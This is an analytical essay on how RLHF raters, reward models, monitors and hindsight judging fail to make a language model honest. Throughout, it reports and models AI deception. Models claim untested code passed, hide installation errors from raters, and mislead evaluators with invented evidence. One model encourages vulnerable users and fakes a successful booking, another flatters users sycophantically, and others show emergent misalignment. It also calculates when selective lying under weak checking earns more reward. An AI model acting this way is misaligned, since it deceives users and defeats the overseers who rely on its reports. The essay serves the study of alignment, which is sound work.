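The complaint that a language model never faces "the same judge" twice combines five properties that a judge can have separately. The villager's neighbour has all five: she remembers his lie, has a reason to care about it, remains the same person from year to year, talks to other villagers, and can wait to see whether he keeps a promise before she judges it. The user who comes back angry on Friday has the first two. For example, a clerk who has served one court for forty years may remember none of the defendants, and a lender who looks up a stranger's credit record knows how he has treated other lenders without having met him.

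The table compares six judges. The entries for AI training describe common practice, and a developer could change many of them.

| Judge | Same over time? | Remembers the individual? | Confers with other judges? | Has a stake in the truth? | Judges after the consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | Yes, for decades | Yes | Yes, through gossip | Yes, her own money | Often |
| Paid rater | No | Rarely, since answers arrive unsigned | Rarely | Small, unless pay depends on accuracy | Rarely |
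| Reward model | Yes, until retraining | No | No, though it pools many raters' choices | No | Only if its raters did |
| AI grader with written principles | Yes, while the grader and principles stay the same | Only if the developer supplies a record | Only if the developer arranges it | No | Only if it receives the outcome |
| Automatic checker | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, for the results it tests |
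| End user | Sometimes | Often | Sometimes, but rarely in a way that affects the reward | Yes | Sometimes |

### Raters who change and do not confer

Raters who each score a few answers and never talk to one another are like strangers who cannot gossip. In Kandori's model, such strangers can still enforce cooperation by defecting against the next person they meet after being cheated. But a rater who catches a lie has no reason to mark down the next, unrelated answer, and if she did, training would not link the low score to the lie.

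There are good reasons not to tell raters who wrote an answer. In the human tests for *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the researchers did not tell evaluators whether an answer came from the model before or after training, to keep the comparison fair. Knowing that someone has lied before helps a judge catch him lying again, but it can also make her doubt him when he tells the truth.

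Changing raters gives only weak protection against tricks if people have the same blind spots, because a lie that fools one person may also fool the next. When evaluators in that study judged computer programs, the correlation between two people's verdicts was 0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation between their verdicts and whether the program really worked was only 0.49. If each person's errors were independent, two people's verdicts would be correlated only because both depended on whether the program worked, and the correlation would be about 0.49², or 0.24. The evaluators evidently made many of the same mistakes. Most tried a program on two or three simple inputs and avoided large numbers and long strings, so nearly all of them would miss a program that failed only on those.

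Letting raters confer would help more than turnover, provided that a rater who spots a lie can show the others why it is one. Suppose each rater has an independent 20 percent chance of catching the false claim about testing. Three raters who share what they notice would catch it 49 percent of the time (1 − 0.8³), well above the 30 percent at which training began to favour honesty in the earlier example. If the three vote without conferring, at least two have to catch the lie separately, which happens only about 10 percent of the time, or half as often as a single rater would catch it.

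The neighbour checks the villager's story because she may lose forty coins. A rater loses nothing by approving a false answer, but a developer can pay her for accuracy, at least on questions it already knows the answers to. The evaluators who judged answers about long stories earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. They still misjudged more than 40 percent of the model's pre-RLHF answers. They had only three minutes per question to check an answer against a passage several thousand words long, so more money might not have helped much.

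Some raters may have a stake in something other than the truth. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse raters who care how the finished model behaves and misreport their preferences to influence it, for instance to promote their political views. They prove that a single such rater can, in the worst case, lead one existing training method to an almost arbitrarily bad policy. However, with k raters, any method that gives nobody a reason to misreport may achieve as little as 1/k of the benefit of the best policy. They propose taking the median of the raters' estimated preferences, which limits what anyone gains by exaggerating, but the guarantees require further assumptions. These are worst cases from a mathematical model, and real raters may seldom be so calculating. Unlike the neighbour, whose stake is useful because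 she gains by finding out the truth, these raters gain by changing what the model says.

### The reward model as a pooled judge

A reward model combines many raters' choices into a single standard for judging kinds of answer. According to Siththaranjan and colleagues (cited by Kleine Buening and colleagues), standard RLHF implicitly combines raters' preferences by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often voters prefer it to the others.

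Suppose seven raters in ten prefer an answer that confidently claims the code passed its tests. The other three can program, and notice that nobody ran the tests. The confident answer wins 70 percent of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score it higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. In a village, the three would explain what they noticed, and some of the seven would change their minds. The training data contains the three raters' verdicts without their reasons, so the better-informed raters are outvoted.

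The resulting standard applies to answers, regardless of who wrote them. If two language models write the same sentence, they get the same score, even if one has made many false claims before.

A reward model with fixed parameters always gives the same answer the same score, which makes it easier to exploit. A person who discovers that a friend tricked her is harder to trick the same way again. But a trick that earns a high score from the reward model will keep earning it, and training will keep making that trick more probable.

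With the scores from the earlier example, a trick that fools raters half the time scores 0 on average, less than the 0.4 for an honest admission. If the trick was common in the comparisons that trained the reward model, the model's score for it should be close to that average. But reinforcement learning leads the policy to write answers unlike the ones raters compared, and the reward model can only extrapolate when it scores these new answers. If the trick happens to score 1, it outscores the admission every time. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* describes an experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a language model learned to write longer answers of lower quality from a reward model trained on votes from a question-and-answer website.

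Automatic checkers have the same weakness. In the programming task of *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a program earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for the problem, out of an average of 34. After training, the model produced some programs that were partly wrong but passed every test the human evaluators wrote. Running all the tests would have caught many more errors, and the checker would not have needed any memory of the model's earlier programs.

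Developers can retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons of the policy's latest answers, as Bai and colleagues did about once a week. If raters catch the new trick half the time, its average score falls towards 0 and training begins to remove it. If they catch it only 20 percent of the time, its average score is 0.6, and the retrained model still scores it above an admission. Retraining therefore lets the reward model learn to penalize past tricks, but slowly and only when enough raters see through them.

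Updated raters and reward models can penalize a deceptive tactic without tracking who used it. A cheat therefore can't escape the penalty by changing his name, as he can where people rely on reputation. But the penalty can also fall on honest uses of the same words. If raters learn that "I tested this code" is often false, the retrained reward model may score the sentence lower even when it is true. The policy then has less to gain from actually running the tests, unless the reward model also receives a log that proves they ran.

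### Convincing raters without being correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* became a standard reference for the claim that ordinary training can make a model more persuasive but no more accurate. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Thirty-five freelancers then judged the answers and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each one.

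In one version of the story task, the reward model was trained on people's comparisons of two models' answers from the website Chatbot Arena. Training with it raised human approval by 9.4 percentage points but barely improved accuracy. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 46.7 percent of the earlier answers and 70.2 percent of the later ones. For programs, approval rose by 14.3 points, and the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 percent. The trained models sometimes supported wrong answers with invented evidence, and their programs were harder to read.

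These results from 2024 now look weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found two serious problems in the story task. Training cut the stories off so early that 86 to 88 percent of the questions became unanswerable, and the reward model never received the story. Since the policy usually could not find the answer and the reward model could not check it, the policy could learn little except how to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model chose the same letter for about 98 percent of the questions.

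They then reran the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave both the policy and the reward model the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they kept the newer model but again cut the stories short for the policy and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance. Even then, it did not fall as the reward rose, and such a fall was how they had recognised exploitation in the original setup.

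The original researchers replied, in a forum version of the critique, that shortened texts are common in training software and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read it. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentioned these choices. Their own evidence is also limited, because they reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human study. They would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the programming result. They also accept that optimising for human approval can reward misleading people, and say this has happened in products trained on users' ratings.

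Nobody in either experiment kept a record of the model's past answers. Training taught the model to answer correctly once both it and the judge had access to the story. Because the model gained the story too, better judging can't explain all of the improvement. Still, the model improved greatly under a judge with no memory, so the case for blaming the missing memory is weak.

### Raters who see only part of the work

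An assistant that installs software or searches the web does much of its work where the rater can't see it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can lead to concealment being rewarded, even if the rater reasons sensibly about what she sees.

In their example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and may then try to install a second program, CUDA. It can run that installation openly or add a command that hides any error message. The rater sees only the log. If the log shows only the driver, the assistant either stopped there or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error. The table uses their payoffs, with a penalty of 1 for hiding a failure, and assumes the rater thinks the two explanations are equally likely.

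| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both programs installed | Two successes | 11 | 11 |
| Assistant stopped after the driver | One success | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA failed openly | One success, one error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed and the assistant hid it | One success | −5 | −2 |

The −2 is the average of 1 and −5. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, trying with errors visible is worth (11 − 4)/2, or 3.5, and the rater values it correctly. Trying with errors hidden is worth 3, but the rater values it at (11 − 2)/2, or 4.5, so training favours hiding errors.

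In general, if the penalty for hiding a failure is r, hiding pays whenever the rater's suspicion is below

5/(5 + r).

With r = 1 the threshold is 5/6, so training favours openness only if the rater puts the probability that a short log conceals a failure above 83 percent. With r = 15, a probability just over 25 percent is enough. In simulations with an artificial rater, the learned policy switched from hiding failures to being open about them at the predicted threshold.

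Greater suspicion has a drawback. If CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, the assistant should stop after the driver, which is worth 1. But a rater who is 90 percent suspicious values the short log at −4.4 and an open attempt at −2.5 on average, because its log at least shows that the assistant hid nothing. Training then teaches the assistant to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to avoid suspicion, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification. As with a neighbour who mistakes honest statements for lies, the assistant is penalized for doing the right thing.

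They assume that the rater carries nothing over from one comparison to the next. They also consider a rater who knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly from that knowledge, so that she values every policy correctly on average, even without seeing a log. They consider this case unrealistic, but it is useful because it marks the most a reputation could do. If the rater in the table knew that the assistant always hid its failures, she would value the short log at −5, and hiding would look worth 3 instead of 4.5. The assistant would then do better by working openly, even if no one punished it in a later episode.

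A developer may also correct for the rater's limited view. When Lang and colleagues included the rater's beliefs in the calculation, they fixed three of four simulated cases that had gone wrong. The exception was the case in the table, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had arranged to hide errors. A developer therefore cannot tell from the rater's choices how she would value the two separately.

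Users who rate a chatbot after it has searched the web are in a similar position, because they may never see the pages it read. They have a stake in the answer and may remember the chatbot for years, but that doesn't tell them what it left out.

### A monitor that trains alongside the model

Another remedy is to have a second model monitor the full record of the agent's work. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, argue that a stronger agent will evade a fixed monitor, so they train the monitor as well. The monitor either identifies a deception or reports that it found none. A separate, fixed verifier checks that claim against the record.

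The monitor receives c for exposing a real deception, 0 for correctly reporting that there is none, and −c for a false accusation or a missed deception. A multiple of the monitor's reward is subtracted from the agent's. The only stable outcome is an honest agent with an accurate monitor, provided that the verifier makes no mistakes, some honest policy does as well as any other at the real task, and the penalty outweighs any gain from deception.

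The result can still hold if the verifier makes some mistakes. Suppose the agent has deceived nobody, so reporting no deception should earn 0 and a false accusation should earn −c. If the verifier's average score can be wrong by up to ε, the correct report may earn as little as −ε and the false accusation as much as −c + ε. The correct report is certain to earn more only if ε is less than c/2. The penalty must also be large enough after allowing for these errors.

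Li and colleagues tested the method on agents with 4 to 8 billion parameters. It beat the strongest alternative by 26 percent at reducing deception in a role-playing task. It also did better at completing tasks without deception, by 15.3 percent for search and 39.8 percent for shopping. The advantage persisted when the monitor was notably less capable than the agent.

Like a retrained reward model, the monitor retains in its parameters what it learned from earlier deceptions, but it needs no record of the agent's past behavior. The penalty comes in the same episode as the lie. The fixed verifier may still be a weak point, because a deception that the verifier reliably misses will go unpunished however well the monitor works.

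### Judging after the consequences

A customer wants a television with 8K resolution. A chatbot that can see the product details tells her that two of the three televisions have it, although none does. She rates the conversation highly and buys one. Training rewards the chatbot for the lie before the television arrives and she changes her opinion.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, replace the immediate rating with a hindsight judgement, one that the evaluator makes after learning the consequences. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and might harm real customers, so they simulate them:

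1. A customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. Another model simulates what happens next, including whether the product meets the customer's requirement.
3. The evaluator compares two such encounters with the outcomes in view.

During training, a larger language model played both the customer and the evaluator. The researchers measured the customer's real benefit separately. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid.

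When trained with immediate ratings, one chatbot received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average benefit was −0.71. When trained with hindsight ratings, its average rating fell to 0.41, but the benefit rose to 0.18. In the television example, the chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

Liang and colleagues then tested a different pair of trained chatbots on 200 people. Immediately after the conversation, participants rated the two about equally, with 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. Once buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the scores were 2.65 and 3.71. The regret rate was 64 percent with the first chatbot and 23 percent with the second. Participants used set questions and prewritten replies, so these were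 not natural conversations. The study also measured responses to finished chatbots, whose training used no human hindsight.

The benefit extended somewhat beyond shopping. On separate tests for invented facts, the original model's average accuracy was 0.44. Training on immediate ratings lowered it to 0.43, while hindsight training raised it to 0.50. This is encouraging because sincerity requires honesty across many situations, but greater accuracy need not come from a disposition to say what one believes.

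### How hindsight can fail

Liang and colleagues argue that a chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulated outcome. The simulator can work without reading the conversation, so if it wrongly treats a television as having 8K resolution, nothing the chatbot says will change that. When they used the chatbot's own model as the simulator, it predicted outcomes less accurately than the larger model, but the customers' average benefit was still 0.12.

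However, a chatbot can exploit a mistake without causing it. Suppose the simulator always judges one brand of television suitable when it isn't. The chatbot cannot argue with the simulator, but it can persuade customers to buy that brand, and its hindsight ratings will be excellent. Training would tend to find such a mistake for the same reason it finds the errors of a frozen reward model. The evaluator also sees the conversation, so the chatbot's charm may still influence how she rates a mediocre outcome.

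An AI can sometimes manipulate feedback based on real consequences too. Lang and colleagues imagine an AI that manages a client's investments and falsely reports that they are growing. Waiting a year before judging the AI doesn't help the client if her only information about that year comes from the AI.

Judging in hindsight also checks results more directly than statements, so a false claim about testing still earns a reward if the code happens to work. Suppose untested code works 80 percent of the time. A judge who relied only on whether the code worked would penalise at most 20 percent of the false claims, below the 30 percent needed for honesty to earn more reward than lying. A judge with a log of the tests would catch all of them. In the human shopping study, participants who bought nothing received no further information, so they would not have discovered a lie that put them off a good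 purchase.

Finally, the judge sees only a limited period. Suppose each later step matters γ times as much as the one before it, and outcomes at any single step differ by at most 1. A result in Liang and colleagues' paper implies that the consequences a judge misses after N steps can change the comparison between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, this is 9 for a judge who sees no consequences, about 3.1 for one who sees ten steps of them, and 0.05 for one who sees fifty. The 9 is the same sum as the villager's continuation value when d was 0.9, and in both cases it measures the future beyond the present encounter. The reassurance from seeing more steps fails with the swindler, who makes one late step matter far more than all the earlier ones and so breaks the assumption that each step's outcomes differ by at most 1.

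During training, a judge can lower the reward as soon as a lie is discovered, so hindsight only has to reveal the lie. For lies whose harm appears within the simulated period, hindsight can therefore largely make up for the lack of repeated interaction. But it can't distinguish a sincere model from one that tells the truth only when the outcome would expose a lie, because both earn the same ratings.

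### How much each property matters

Changing the judge does not undermine the argument for sincere AI. A series of different raters can reward honesty if each of them catches enough lies, while a frozen reward model is easy to exploit even though it never changes. Turnover weakens the argument only when a departing rater's knowledge is lost.

A judge with no memory of the individual model is at some disadvantage, because a judge who knows that a model hides its failures can interpret a short log correctly. Complete evidence about the present episode can often make up for the missing memory. Memory would matter more for detecting a swindler who acts honestly every time until the last.

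Raters don't share what they know with each other. This weakens the argument where only a minority of them can recognise a lie, because pooling their votes discards what the minority knows. Developers can fix this by letting raters share evidence before they score an answer, without giving anyone a record of the model's past.

An automatic checker can catch a false claim without having a stake in the truth, so a judge's lack of a stake is not a serious objection. Having a stake makes people check more carefully, but it cannot make up for missing time or evidence. End users, for example, have more at stake than any other judge in training, but they often see the least of the work.

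**Judgement after the consequences.** The objection to ordinary RLHF is strongest here, because an immediate rating rewards whatever looks good before anyone has relied on it. Developers can also restore this property more directly than the others within a single episode, by simulating the consequences before the response is judged. This works only to the extent that the simulated consequences are accurate and reveal the lie.

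## What connects one training episode to the next

The same model takes part in every training episode, although the objection treats episodes as meetings between strangers. Each update changes the parameters used to produce the next answer, so a habit learned in one episode carries over to others. After the model's release, users discuss it with one another, its developer reacts, and some of what people write about it becomes training text for later models. The best argument against the objection is that these connections play the same role for a model that memory and gossip play for a person in a village.

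### What corresponds to a human life

If training resembles natural selection, an episode corresponds to a life, and parameters pass from one episode to the next as genes pass from parent to child. The objection would then be sound for short episodes, because creatures that dealt once with one stranger and then died would never evolve a concern for their reputation.

The same network goes through every episode of a training run and changes along the way, much as a boy does among his friends. Unlike his friends, though, raters don't hold a lie from an earlier episode against the model. Developers also usually stop changing the parameters when the run ends and the model begins its work. So if training resembles learning, a run is more like an upbringing than a whole life, though an upbringing can form lasting habits.

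A series of model versions released under one name comes closest to having a reputation, because the public remembers what earlier versions did. But each version has different parameters, so the public may distrust one model because a different one lied.

### One habit and many judgements

Suppose raters catch 5 percent of lies on half of all tasks and 60 percent on the other half. With the earlier scores (1 for a believed lie, −1 for a caught one and 0.4 for an honest admission), three policies earn the following averages.

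| Policy | Poorly checked tasks | Well checked tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest everywhere | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Lies everywhere | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.35 |
| Lies only on poorly checked tasks | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |

A model that could only lie everywhere or nowhere would learn to be honest, even though lying earns more reward on the poorly checked half of its tasks. Honesty earns only 0.05 more per answer on average, but that difference reaches twice its standard error after about 1,400 scored lies, and a large training run can include millions. A villager tells far fewer lies that matter, so he might stay lucky all his life. But if more than about 55 percent of tasks were poorly checked, the same averaging would teach this model to lie everywhere, including where raters usually catch it.

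The selective policy beats both of the others, and it needs only a weak clue to which tasks are which. If the model guesses right with probability a, the lies it tells where it expects poor checking earn an average reward of 0.9a − 0.2(1 − a). That exceeds the 0.4 reward for honesty once a is above about 0.55, which is only slightly better than the 0.5 it would get by guessing at random. A developer can respond by making thorough checks unpredictable. Every lie then faces the average detection rate of 32.5 percent, just above the 30 percent beyond which honesty earns more reward than lying.

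A villager can also lie only about what his neighbours can't check. But if they do catch him, they stop believing him about boundaries, livestock and everything else. When the chance of detection is 5 percent, the total penalty for getting caught has to reach 12 to deter a lie, and losing everyone's trust on every subject might well be that bad. In training, getting caught in a lie about a test lowers the score of that answer, but an invented claim about history still scores as well as before.

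In the village, the neighbours connect one lie with another, but in training that connection has to come from how the model generalises. Penalising one kind of lie has to make other kinds less likely too.

### Whether models learn the general habit or the selective one

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) measured such a connection in small language models. In one of their tasks, a model has to say whether a program is correct. The answer "correct" always earns a reward b because nobody checks it, so the model can bluff by giving that answer for a buggy program. The answer "buggy" earns a reward r only if the model supplies an input on which the program fails.

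If training on one program did not affect the others, the model would learn to report bugs whenever p̃r exceeded b, where p̃ is roughly how often its attempts to prove a bug succeed. But "correct" is the right answer on the remaining programs, and rewarding it there makes the bluff more likely too. Honesty on the buggy programs therefore rises only if

p̃r/b > 1 + κ,

where κ is the pull of the correct programs. It grows with the coupling, which compares how far an update on one class of item moves the verdict on the other class with how far it moves the verdict within its own.

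The main experiments used logic puzzles with the same structure, in which the model says whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. In one model the coupling before reinforcement learning was 1.03, so an update on any puzzle shifted the verdicts on all of them almost equally. Once the model gave the same verdict every time on the easier class, there were no differing answers to compare, so those puzzles no longer affected the updates. When rewards slightly favoured honesty, honest verdicts fell from 99 percent to between 84 and 94 percent, then recovered to between 94 and 98 percent. The model began with one habit for all the puzzles and learned to treat the two classes separately.

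It needed training on both classes to do so. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained a coding model on buggy programs alone, it reported far more bugs from the start, but within 30 steps it was also calling every correct program buggy, though it had recognised 80 percent of them as correct before training. In both experiments, the training spread a verdict rather than honesty, so a penalty for false claims about testing might similarly teach a model to avoid certain words.

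Their reasoning also suggests what would happen with the two kinds of task in the table, where lying scores 0.6 less than honesty on well checked tasks and 0.5 more on poorly checked ones. If the model starts out lying equally often on both, the penalties reduce lying on both as long as the coupling is above about 0.83. But lies on the well checked tasks then become rare, so raters have fewer to penalise and the pressure towards honesty fades. Lying keeps its 0.5 advantage on the poorly checked tasks, so it should eventually rise again there unless the coupling is complete.

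Some research suggests that models generalise much more widely than this. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models also began to lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character it wants its Claude models to have, raises the concern that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that doesn't serve the user, might conclude that it is the kind of entity that puts protecting itself first. If penalties for lying generalised as widely, catching lies on some tasks could make a model honest on the rest.

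Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that harmless examples can confine the effect. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which a fifth were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model then gave no misaligned answers to their ordinary test questions. But when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, rather than a road trip, 8.7 percent of the answers were misaligned.

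Insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful answers had a similar effect. After training on a mix with 20 percent insecure code, GPT-4o almost never misbehaved in the usual tests, but 22.3 percent of its answers were misaligned when it was instructed to write them as Python strings. Even training on 10,000 further examples of good conduct did not remove this response to coding cues. So the models learned something between the general policy and the selective one. Their misconduct went well beyond recipes and code, but it appeared mainly in settings that resembled the bad examples.

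Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules to find a model that fitted one narrow dataset equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example, which suggests that training readily produces the broader change. Other work gives reasons for caution. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but the effect depended largely on the length of the responses. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says that the reason for the wide generalisation is contested, and that measured rates of misalignment change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

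These experiments mostly trained models to imitate examples. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, instead trained models on approval from simulated users. In one setting, where a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, the model advised people tempted by drugs or violence. Even when only 2 percent of these users were easily influenced, it learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encourage them to give in, while giving the others proper advice.

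That is selective misconduct learned from reward, though the researchers chose cues that made the vulnerable users fairly easy to recognise. Shared parameters therefore offer some protection against lies that a model can't distinguish from those raters catch, but much less when the wording of a request reveals how closely anyone will check the answer.

### Incentives that cross episodes

Even when one episode can affect the reward in another, a learning algorithm may ignore the connection. Carlsmith's game of taking and giving is based on an experiment in Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next, so an agent that always cooperates earns 0 a round and one that always defects earns −0.5. The researchers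 set the algorithm to maximize only the current round's reward, which should have taught the agent to defect.

An incentive is hidden if it exists but the learner behaves as though it did not. In the experiments, the incentive to cooperate almost always stayed hidden with a simple policy gradient. That changed with the addition of population-based training, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents that happened to cooperate tended to earn more, so the method made more copies of them.

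The incentive also emerged without selection among agents. In three of five runs with another algorithm, Q-learning, the agent cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time. Q-learning estimates the average reward for each action. The agent usually repeated its last action, so it mostly cooperated in rounds that followed cooperation, when rewards were high whichever action it chose. This made cooperation look more rewarding in the current round than it was.

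Selection among whole runs could in principle produce a model that protects its reputation. In the earlier example, where raters keep a file and mark down the answers that follow a caught lie, ordinary updates still reinforce lying when 25 percent of lies are caught. But once the later deductions are counted, a copy of the model that always lies earns an average reward of 0.25, while one that is always honest earns 0.4. A developer who trained many copies and kept those with the highest total reward would keep the honest ones.

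This route combines a judge who remembers with selection that, much like natural selection, takes account of the whole record. It would probably be weak in practice. A developer may compare a handful of saved copies, but a run contains a vast number of updates, which have already pushed every copy towards lying.

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy, context swapping, which shows how changing raters could block this route altogether. Agents rotate among copies of the environment, so the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever agent arrives next. In the prisoner's dilemma, this brought cooperation back down to nearly its original level. If raters rotated among competing copies of a language model in the same way, a rater who had caught one copy lying would apply her suspicion to a different copy, so selection could no longer favour the honest copy.

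Krueger and colleagues consider such incentives hazardous. In their simulation of a news site, population-based training improved predictions of users' clicks but also changed users' interests faster. Context swapping did not solve the problem. A language model selected for its results across many episodes might similarly learn to make raters more gullible instead of earning their trust.

### The reputation of model versions

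Anthropic argues that Claude is "in an unusually repeated game" because it talks with so many people, and that a lie that seems harmless on one occasion can severely damage trust in Claude afterwards. The argument is strong on whether such lies would be discovered. Suppose a model tells the same lie in 10,000 conversations, far more than any villager could, and each conversation has one chance in a thousand of leading to public exposure. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99 percent.

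It is less clear that the model has anything to lose. If a lie is exposed, the company may lose customers and may retire the model, but neither lowers the reward for the conversation in which the model lied. The v in the inequality for honesty is the value of later dealings to the company, and training does not automatically make those dealings valuable to the model.

A model can still read the argument, since Anthropic writes the constitution primarily for Claude and uses it in training. It might adopt honesty after learning the reasons for it. But a model that was honest only because of this argument would be ready to lie when exposure seemed unlikely or when it was about to be replaced. Anthropic gives other reasons first, including the place of honesty in human ethics and people's growing need to trust what AIs tell them. It also asks Claude to avoid even white lies, which many people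 consider harmless.

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in 2025 is a useful test of what public reaction can do. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April, and users soon found that it flattered them, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported even delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

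OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this reward weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

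Before the release, a small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users. Within days of release, public opinion had turned against the model. People who rate replies separately don't confer, but when users publish what they saw, they help others recognise flattery in their own conversations. Such discussion may not explain the whole difference between the early users' reaction and the public's, because people can also tire of flattery with longer use.

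The flattering model learned nothing from its withdrawal, because OpenAI stopped offering it and did not update its parameters in response to the public's anger. But the reaction did change how OpenAI develops later versions. The company promised to test for sycophancy in its review process and to treat problems such as deception as grounds for blocking a launch. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to change its training techniques.

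A test before launch only selects among finished models, but a change in training can give the next model different dispositions. Public reaction can therefore influence a later model's motives, but only through what its developer decides to reward. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so selection among versions happens over far fewer generations than in the evolutionary simulations. A developer can partly make up for this by working out what went wrong, which natural selection cannot do. But the developer will still mostly correct faults that someone has noticed, so a model that flattered users more subtly might have stayed in use.

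### Writing about AI as gossip

Articles about the GPT-4o update may end up in the training text of later models, giving them a record of their predecessors' conduct, but this record doesn't necessarily work as gossip does among people.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied what the training text contained about AI. They then asked each model, in the role of an AI assistant, to choose between two actions, such as building a successor that followed its developers' goals or secretly making the successor loyal to the model's own values. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before any post-training.

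| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary text plus stories of misaligned AIs | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary text plus stories of well-behaved AIs | 9 | 6 |

The added stories made up only about 1 percent of the text. The good examples' influence extended to answers to questions that the researchers had not used to write them, but the bad examples' influence did not.

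When the miller hears that the villager lies, he refuses to give him credit, which gives the villager a reason to reform. When a model learns from its training text that AIs lie, it may become more likely to lie, because the text changes the model itself rather than how others treat it. A bad reputation can therefore encourage the behaviour it describes. These documents were also about AIs in general, so a model could pick up a reputation it had done nothing to earn.

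The influence partly persisted through post-training. When Tice and colleagues instructed the finished models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs made misaligned choices 9 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the one trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra stories of AI misconduct also behaved better than the ordinary one, so bad press for AI doesn't necessarily produce dishonest models. One explanation the researchers suggest is that early exposure to bad conduct makes it easier for later training to target.

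Stories in which an AI lies and suffers for it might work more like gossip. A model that learned that OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update for flattering users could conclude that it should avoid flattery, or only flattery that people notice. The comparison between stories of good and bad behaviour doesn't show which lesson it would learn.

Text can also pass a disposition directly from one model to another. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers trained original copies of GPT-4.1 on descriptions that a misaligned copy wrote about itself. They showed slightly higher rates of misalignment than the copy that wrote the descriptions. Descriptions from an ordinary copy had no similar effect. This resembles inheritance more than gossip, because the models trained on the text came to resemble the model that wrote it.

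### Sincerity learned from human text

Perhaps models don't need repeated interaction of their own to become sincere, just as people don't need to repeat their ancestors' evolution. A language model first learns to continue human writing, much of it by people who became honest through a lifetime of dealing with others. To predict their letters, apologies and arguments well, it has to capture how sincere people behave, and it may acquire some of their dispositions. The lack of repeated interaction in reinforcement learning would then matter less, because such interaction had already shaped the people whose writing the model learned from.

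In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Steven Byrnes considers which of three kinds of future AI would have anything like Approval Reward, the inborn response to other people's opinions that he thinks makes people take pride in honesty.

- **Systems based on language models.** Imitating people has given today's models some of the behaviour that Approval Reward produces. Pessimists reply that this behaviour is fake, brittle or unstable, and will break down as models become more powerful. Byrnes does not take a side, partly because he doubts that language models will lead to human-level AI at all.
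- **Reinforcement learning agents.** They will have no Approval Reward unless programmers build it in, and nobody yet knows how to do that.
- **Agents that maximise a fixed measure of value.** Under the usual assumptions, Byrnes thinks Approval Reward does not even fit this framework.

Current language models learn from both imitation and reward, so they fall somewhere between his first two categories. The more reward reshapes them, the less we can rely on what they learned by imitating humans.

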